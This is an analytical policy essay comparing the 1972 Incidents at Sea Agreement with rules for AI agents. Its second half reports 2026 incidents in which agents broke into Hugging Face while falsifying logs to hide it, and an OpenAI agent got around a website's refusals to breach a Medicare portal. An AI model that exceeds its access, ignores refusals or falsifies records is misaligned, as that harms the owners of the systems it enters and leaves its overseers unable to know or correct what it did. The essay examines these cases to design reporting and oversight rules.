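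This is the strongest of the campaigners' arguments, but it depends on whether smaller accidents come first. Suppose the chance of an irreversible disaster is 1 per cent a year. If nothing changes, the chance of one within 50 years is about 40 per cent, and a review that responds only to disasters cannot lower it. Now suppose that reviews of minor accidents reduce the danger by a tenth each year. The 50-year chance falls to just under 10 per cent. A ban that governments obey only half the time, halving the danger from the start, would leave the 50-year chance at 22 per cent. The ban would still be safer for the first 16 years, because the reviews need time to work.

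The American and Soviet navies learned from accidents far smaller than a nuclear war, including ship collisions and a bomber crash. Military drones will probably produce plenty of similar warnings, since they will collide and lose their communication links long before one starts a war. It is less clear that an AI system able to copy itself beyond anyone's control would first do so on a small, harmless scale, or that someone using AI to make a pathogen would fail publicly before succeeding.

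Irreversibility is a reason to act in advance, but both bans and rules of conduct can do that. A navy can, for example, require two officers to approve a launch, or keep a system disconnected until it passes a test. However, each navy sets these rules for itself and can quietly relax them. Bans can be broken quietly too. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining the Biological Weapons Convention of 1975, which the Global Call cites as proof that rivals can cooperate. That convention had no inspectors, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention has them and has overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stocks. For inspectors, AI looks more like biology than chemistry, because forbidden work can use the same buildings and equipment as permitted work.

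### The three agreements of May 1972

The Moscow summit allows a rough comparison of how long prohibitions and rules of conduct last. The United States and the Soviet Union signed INCSEA on 25 May 1972, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and SALT I the next day.

| Agreement | What it asked of each side | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| INCSEA | Safe behaviour near the other side's ships and aircraft | Still in force after more than 50 years |
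| ABM Treaty | No more than two missile-defence sites, later one, with 100 interceptors at each | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| SALT I | A freeze on the number of strategic missile launchers | Expired in 1977; later treaties limited strategic weapons |

The last of those later treaties, New START, expired in February 2026 with no agreed successor, according to Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'*. In Shenzhen that November, the three presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date. Putin said nobody would have to comply with their declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

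Drafting explains part of the difference in how long these agreements lasted. SALT I was meant to last five years, and New START allowed only one extension, while INCSEA renews itself every three years unless someone objects. Drafting does not explain why the ABM Treaty, which had no end date, lasted only 30 years. An expiry date also suggests that a treaty demands a lot, because governments are reluctant to freeze their arsenals permanently.

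*Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), a study of missile-launch warnings, similarly finds that modest, clearly defined agreements between two countries have lasted, while broad and intrusive ones often failed. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other before launching ballistic missiles, and the United States and Russia still do. Later plans for a joint data-exchange centre and for more intrusive notices before and after launches failed because of missile defence and a lack of trust.

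That study compares one kind of notification with another, so it is better evidence about ambition than about whether bans or rules of conduct last longer. Some bans have lasted very well. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbade nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped such tests and never resumed them. The treaty is nine years older than INCSEA, and violations are easy to detect because a test in the open air spreads fallout across borders. But it let all three countries keep testing underground, so they could still develop new weapons.

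Agreements may therefore last mainly because they require little. INCSEA required both navies to change some habits, but neither gave up a ship or a mission, and each could break the rules now and then without leaving the agreement. The 2016 review went ahead even after Russian aircraft made passes at USS Donald Cook that year. INCSEA's durability is poor evidence that it controls how either navy behaves.

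What counts as a small commitment also depends on the country. Alberque and colleagues report that China has refused a launch-notification agreement with the United States because it worries about operational security and intelligence gathering. China did notify Washington of a long-range missile test in 2024, so it was apparently willing to send a warning when it chose but not to promise one every time.

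A treaty can achieve something even if it later ends. For three decades the ABM Treaty barred Washington and Moscow from building national missile defences. Technical problems might have stopped them anyway, but the treaty at least prohibited something expensive that some people in both governments wanted. If success means changing what a government would otherwise have done, the ABM Treaty may have achieved more than the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which is still in force.

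### Bans for a few acts and rules for the rest

Most of the people involved want both prohibitions and rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the others. The president of the Geneva conference said the next two years would clarify which weapons governments can prohibit and which they can only regulate. Before the talks ended, France was looking for a mix of binding and non-binding provisions, according to *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, a summary by the news aggregator Head Topics.

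The Americans and Soviets took a mixed approach too. Alberque and colleagues write that in early talks on strategic arms, the Soviets wanted restrictions on submarines and nuclear-armed aircraft, while the Americans wanted notice of missile launches and nuclear accidents. SALT I and the ABM Treaty limited weapons, and separate agreements, including INCSEA, dealt with accidents and encounters.

For AI, it makes sense to prohibit the few irreversible acts and to use rules of conduct for daily contact between forces. The prohibitions should cover any decision by software to launch a nuclear weapon. They should also cover nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft, which even the proposals for an autonomous incidents agreement would rule out. Governments would give up little that they want in either case. Judging by the record of 1972, that improves the chance that a ban would last, but it also means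 the ban would change less than its supporters hope.

Autonomous weapons that hunt people are harder to classify, because the good reasons for banning them have little to do with running out of chances to learn. The deaths they cause are irreversible, but so are deaths from rifle fire, and no government thinks that alone is a reason to ban rifles. The case for a ban rests more on the laws of war, on who is responsible for a mistake, and on the danger that armed groups and criminals will get the weapons.

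A ban's effect also depends on which countries join. Some observers want willing governments to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as they did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. That would avoid a Russian veto and might make the weapons disreputable enough that fewer countries buy them. But it would not bind Russia or the United States, whose forces are among the most likely to meet each other's drones. By contrast, INCSEA's two original members were the United States and the Soviet Union, whose navies kept colliding with each other.

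Under a mixed approach, governments may agree on the easy half and postpone the rest, as the US and Soviet navies postponed agreement on fixed distances in 1972.

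## Whether rules of conduct can govern AI agents and the companies that run them

Most AI systems that act on their own are AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction. They interact mostly with other people's computers and never with warships. In 2026 several agents broke into such computers without being told to. The companies that ran the agents and the victims then faced questions like those the U.S. and Soviet navies had settled in 1972, such as how to tell who a vessel or an agent belongs to and who must report what to whom.

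### Who noticed the incidents of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a security exercise. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company found four days later, on 20 July, that its own agents were probably responsible.

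On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during security tests, Anadolu Agency reported. The earliest test took place in April, three to four months before the disclosure.

The third case began when OpenAI asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicines. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia). WBOI's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) misdates the breach to 18 July. The agent retrieved some non-public data, but the portal held only aggregate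 statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched the records of billions of agent runs for similar behaviour. By 12 August its security team had logged the Medicare breach. The Australian government had not noticed the breach, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an inquiry would examine why.

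All three incidents came from companies' own tests. Rules written only for the products that customers use would have missed every one of them.

### The Medicare breach on the Navy's timetable

The U.S. Navy expects a prompt message about any incident and a full report within 15 working days. OpenAI logged the breach on 12 August. If it had followed the Navy's timetable from that date, Australia would have heard within days and had a full report by 2 September. OpenAI first wrote on 10 September, 29 days after logging the breach and 84 days after it happened.

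OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The Navy does not accept that reason for delaying a first message. OpenAI had some reason to be cautious, because a search through billions of runs will probably produce false alarms. But a company can state in its first message that the facts are provisional.

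OpenAI also sent the message to the wrong place, emailing a mailbox where members of the public report security flaws, at 2.42 in the morning. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, found it in a routine check almost 36 hours later. Because OpenAI had described the matter as a "security vulnerability", they assessed it as one and rated its impact as low. They took the portal offline on 15 September. The office of the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, heard about it on 19 September, and he told the public five days later.

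OpenAI did not know about the breach for the first 55 of the 98 days before that announcement. It took another 29 days to send notice, and the Australian government had the notice for the last 14. Albanese complained, with good reason, about OpenAI's delay and how it sent the notice. But the longest delay came before OpenAI knew there was anything to report, and a ship's crew doesn't have that delay because they are present when the incident happens.

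This weakens any deadline that runs from discovery. Suppose one company searches its agents' records every week and reports a breach within 15 days of finding it, while another searches once a year and reports within three days. The first company's victims wait about 19 days on average for a report, and the second's wait about six months. Yet only the second company would meet a three-day deadline. Requiring companies to search their agents' records regularly would probably do more good than shortening the deadline.

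### Reporting deadlines in law

In California, New York and the European Union, the deadline for reporting an AI incident runs from when the company learns of it. California's rule is in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, and New York's is in the RAISE Act. The European deadlines are in a voluntary code of practice that developers of the most capable models can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In September 2026, OpenAI announced its own framework for disclosing misbehaviour by its models. An Australian official, citing news reports, said the framework's targets were six or twelve business days.

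| Rule | Deadline | Who receives the report | If the clock had started on 12 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | A state office | 15 August |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office | 17 August, as a cybersecurity breach |
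| OpenAI's own targets | 6 business days, or 12 after a minor investigation | The public | 20 or 28 August |
| California's act | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State authorities | 27 August |
| U.S. Navy's instruction | A prompt message, then a full report in 15 working days | The Navy's own command, which can tell the other side | 2 September |

OpenAI's email of 10 September would have been too late for all of these deadlines, but probably none of the laws applied. New York's was not yet in force. California's covers "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and the Medicare agent hurt nobody. European officials might not consider a look at aggregate statistics on an Australian server a serious breach.

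The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify under California law. The state's definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade the developer's controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Agents that falsify logs might meet the first condition, but whether they meet the second is open to dispute.

Under all three legal regimes, the report goes to a regulator, and none requires the company to tell the organisation whose computers its agent entered. At sea, this would be like hitting a yacht and reporting it only to the harbour master at home. OpenAI's targets have a different problem, because they are for telling the public. When news of the framework reached Canberra, Services Australia's head of information security wanted OpenAI to agree to publish nothing about Medicare without mutual consent. A victim needs to be told privately before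 the public is, so that it can repair the flaw before other intruders learn of it.

### Signals and keeping clear

Notice is the part of INCSEA that governments have copied furthest. The other parts have equivalents too, though most are partial.

| Part of INCSEA | Nearest equivalent in late 2026 | Who runs it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification and signals | Names and signatures that bots attach to web requests; standard refusal codes | Standards bodies, websites, AI companies | A duty to use them; a signal that an agent is out of control |
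| Keeping clear | Laws against computer intrusion; each company's limits on its own agents | Governments and companies | A shared rule on what an agent does after a refusal |
| Prompt notice | Incident laws, companies' targets, mailboxes for security flaws | Regulators, companies, victims | A duty to tell the victim |
| Evidence | The victim's server logs and the operator's records | Each side separately | Records that agents cannot alter and both sides can compare |
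| Accountable commander | The company as a whole | Executives and courts | A named person who answers for particular agents |
| Regular review | Pledges to admit outside evaluators; the US-China AI dialogue | Companies; two governments | A fixed meeting at which victims can present cases |

The web had signals for bots long before it had AI agents. Since 1994, site owners have been able to post a file called robots.txt that lists the pages automated visitors should leave alone. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, adopted the format in 2022 and warned that it is no substitute for access controls. Servers also answer requests with numbered codes, which work much like INCSEA's table of signals. Code 403 means the server understood the request but refuses it, and 429 means the visitor is sending too many requests.

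The Medicare agent apparently received signals of this kind. Albanese says in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* that blocks were clearly "telling the AI agent, 'no'" and that the agent found a way around them. A larger vocabulary of signals would not have helped, because the agent carried on after a plain refusal.

Identification is less advanced. Bots usually state a name with each request, but anyone can give a false one. An IETF working group has been developing a way for bots to sign their requests cryptographically, so that websites can check who sent them. OpenAI began signing requests from its ChatGPT agent in 2025. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) goes further, proposing an identifier for each running copy of an AI system, linked to information such as whom to contact if it malfunctions.

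INCSEA has worked with much less identification. Its radio calls name only the navy, and an agent's signature that named only the company would likewise tell a website's owner whom to contact. But signing is optional. It is most needed in the companies' own tests, and a company that tests its agents on the open web has little excuse for leaving them unsigned.

Keeping clear may be easier to define for AI agents than for ships, because a website's refusal is much easier to identify than the point at which one ship is too close to another. Companies could agree that an agent must stop when a site refuses it and tell a person before trying another route. Programmers can build that rule into the agent, and investigators can check the logs to see whether the agent followed it.

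The rule would not fit every case. A badly configured server may hand over private files without refusing the request, and some sites turn away every automated visitor, including those working for a blind user. A person may also have a legitimate way to get the data after a first refusal, such as logging in. The rule would still have covered the Medicare case. It might also have produced a warning before the breach, because the agent had already failed to get non-public data from the health institute. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said in September that the agent's contact with that institute and two other sites appeared "entirely normal". The later timeline suggests this was too generous, though the contact did no apparent harm.

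### Evidence and an accountable commander

The agent's operator can have better evidence than a ship's camera provides. The operator's records can show each step the agent took and sometimes what it wrote to itself as it worked. The victim has only its own server logs. Services Australia checked its logs to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI admitted, roughly as two navies compare their charts. Even so, according to WBOI, the government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed officials on 22 September.

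The Hugging Face agents' attempt to falsify logs has no close naval counterpart. The Soviet bomber crew could not reach the camera on the Essex. An agent's operator therefore needs to store the agent's records where the agent cannot change them, and the victim needs its own record of what happened on its servers. Outsiders can also help, as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, did when it published an independent investigation of the agents' behaviour on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack.

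Responsibility for an agent's actions is harder to assign. Marles stressed that the Medicare breach "was unintended" and that nobody had asked the agent to do it. The same is true of many collisions at sea, but a captain still answers for what his helmsman does. Somebody at OpenAI chose to give an agent without the usual public safeguards access to the web, even if nobody intended the breach.

When people and software both contribute to a mistake, it can also be hard to tell who made it. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop that OpenAI hosted with the University of California, Berkeley, the ship's Aegis combat system first identified the airliner as a military aircraft and then corrected the error, but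 the crew kept to the first identification. The commander of a nearby ship had correctly judged that the aircraft was civilian, but he didn't say so because he thought Aegis was more likely to be right.

The investigators could at least question the two commanders. For AI agents, the nearest equivalent today is the company, and in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, took Albanese's complaint. Under a better arrangement, a named employee would approve each test on the open web, have the power to stop it, and have to explain it afterwards. Australia is also considering whether anyone committed a crime. Criminal law is an awkward fit for such cases because guilt usually depends on what a person intended, while INCSEA lets one navy complain about dangerous conduct without proving a motive.

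### A review between equals

Under INCSEA, two navies meet every year, and each can accuse the other. OpenAI and Services Australia have no such relationship. Albanese complained to Altman while both were in New York for the UN General Assembly, and nothing commits them to meet again next year to review new cases.

Outside evaluators could do part of the job. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding third-party evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as ANI reported. INCSEA was less intrusive, since neither navy had to carry the other's officers. An evaluator inside OpenAI might have shortened the 29-day wait after 12 August. But evaluators depend on the company for access, and unless they are free to warn a victim themselves, they will improve the company's internal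 checks without giving the victim a say.

The other possible forum is between governments. On 25 September 2026, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States announced a channel with China for incidents involving "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred name for AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official versions, which are almost identical except that China calls the technology AI. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not say when the AI channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what each side would share.

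It had taken about three years to get that far. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) traces the idea to high-level talks near San Francisco in 2023. When the two sides met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said China sees American proposals to limit a capability as a trap. Both governments returned to the idea in spring 2026 because of Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities.

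Little has visibly happened under the agreement since. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the two sides had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details. He had rejected global regulation of AI the day before.

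That same week, American and Chinese officers met in Shanghai for their annual maritime talks. According to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), they reviewed how each side had applied the rules for encounters and chose topics for a 2027 working group. The talks have not stopped dangerous flying, but the officers know when they will meet and what they will discuss, which is not yet true of the AI channel.

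The channel's usefulness will depend on its threshold for alerts. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an agent getting unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the Medicare portal had been Chinese, the breach would have met Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. A low threshold produces more alerts, which officials may stop reading, but it also lets both sides practise on minor cases, as the two navies did in their review.

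Triolo also said that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. If the Medicare portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, for example, Washington could not have warned Beijing until OpenAI told Washington, and no law clearly obliged OpenAI to do so. Chinese investigators might meanwhile have found the intrusion, traced it to American computers and wondered whether a company or an intelligence agency was behind it. A message 84 days later would have come too late to prevent that misunderstanding.

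People must also be willing to use the channel. During the crisis over a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese military did not take a call from the US defence secretary. Shoker and colleagues cite one researcher's explanation that people in the Chinese system try to avoid blame for mistakes. Sending an AI alert would be harder than answering a call, because the side whose agent misbehaved would have to report its own failure.

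### What became of the 2023 measures

The Berkeley workshop proposed six measures: hotlines, incident sharing, system cards, marks that identify AI-generated content, joint testing and exercises, and shared datasets and evaluations. System cards, which describe a model's uses, limits and test results, have had the most success, and the leading American developers now publish them for their major models. Shoker and colleagues warned that outsiders can struggle to verify such documents. The Medicare breach showed another limit: a card for a public model provides little information about an internal agent that lacks the same safeguards.

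Evaluations have also spread, partly because a company can publish a test without giving away its model. Shoker and colleagues thought competitors could therefore cooperate on safety, because safety research is separate from performance research. Horowitz, writing later about military AI, is less sure the two can be separated. Tests of whether an agent stops when refused look fairly safe to share, but a detailed test of hacking skill could help a rival improve its own model's hacking.

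OpenAI and Anthropic did joint testing in 2025, when they tested each other's models and published the results. Joint testing between the United States and China has gone no further than an exchange of methods that Bessent expects. An industry standard and a requirement in the EU's AI Act have advanced the marking of AI-generated content, but marking addresses faked videos and documents and does little about agents that break into computers.

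The law on incident sharing has advanced, but a problem the workshop identified remains unsolved. Participants could not agree on what counts as an incident, why anyone would report one, or how to ensure accuracy while protecting trade secrets and users' privacy. They suggested a body modelled on the emergency response teams that handle cyberattacks. California, New York and the EU have since written definitions, but these are aimed at much graver harm than a breached statistics portal. The navies learned mostly from minor incidents, and these laws would leave many comparable AI incidents unreported.

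The hotline now exists as an agreement. Overall, measures that a company could adopt alone have progressed further than those that needed a rival government's consent.

The workshop also excluded cyber risks, the subject that mattered most in 2026, on the grounds that UN groups, NATO and legal scholars were already working on rules for states in cyberspace and the topic deserved its own forum. Under a UN norm agreed in 2015, states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts. The word "knowingly" makes the norm a poor fit for the agent incidents. The American government presumably did not know about the Medicare breach in June, and neither did OpenAI.

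### Where agents differ from ships

INCSEA lasted partly because each navy could harass the other in return. Services Australia and most hospitals, universities and small companies have no agents that could harass OpenAI in return, so a rule that relies on fear of retaliation will not protect them.

The 1973 protocol offers a partial answer, because the civilian ships it covers cannot threaten a warship, but each has a government that can raise the case. Australia can likewise act for Services Australia by prosecuting, ending its purchases of OpenAI's products or changing the law, and the Medicare breach has already strengthened its case for AI safety legislation in 2027. A small firm, or a poor country that provides little of OpenAI's revenue, has much less leverage. For them, OpenAI's home regulator would have to accept complaints from foreign victims and press the company for answers.

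Attribution is a more practical difficulty. A sailor can read a ship's hull number through binoculars, but an intruder's activity on a server may look like ordinary traffic or like someone else's activity. Hugging Face announced its breach before OpenAI identified the agents as its own. Signed requests would help identify agents whose operators want to be identified, but not an agent that drops its signature.

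The DMA Agreement's clause on interference is a better model here than INCSEA, because the injured side does not have to prove who is responsible. Under an equivalent rule for agents, a victim could send the traces of an intrusion to every large operator. Each operator would search its records, stop any agent responsible and answer within a few days. This could work while only a few companies run agents capable of a serious breach, but it would work less well for models that anyone can download and run. An operator could also lie, though employees with access to the same logs might expose it.

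The remaining objection is that an agent may break a rule that its operator has accepted in good faith. Soviet admirals had a milder version of this problem with their young captains, but a captain who broke the rules risked his next posting. Nobody can punish an agent that way, and an agent that falsifies logs may also keep its operator from learning what it did.

The best reply is to place the duty on the operator, which can be punished and can change how its agents behave. Even a careful operator running agents at this scale should expect some violations. If an agent misbehaves in one run out of 100 million, two billion runs will produce about 20 incidents. Companies therefore need a procedure for handling incidents as well as better agents. They also need to learn enough from small breaches to prevent irreversible ones, because an agent can do a lot of damage before anyone reads an alert.

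Companies that run AI agents have more control than the navies did in one respect, because they can stop running a faulty agent the same day. The Soviet Navy needed its destroyers at sea and could not keep them all in port while it worked out why one had hit USS Walker. A company that stops an agent will lose money and perhaps fall behind a competitor, which gives it a reason to want the same rule for everyone.
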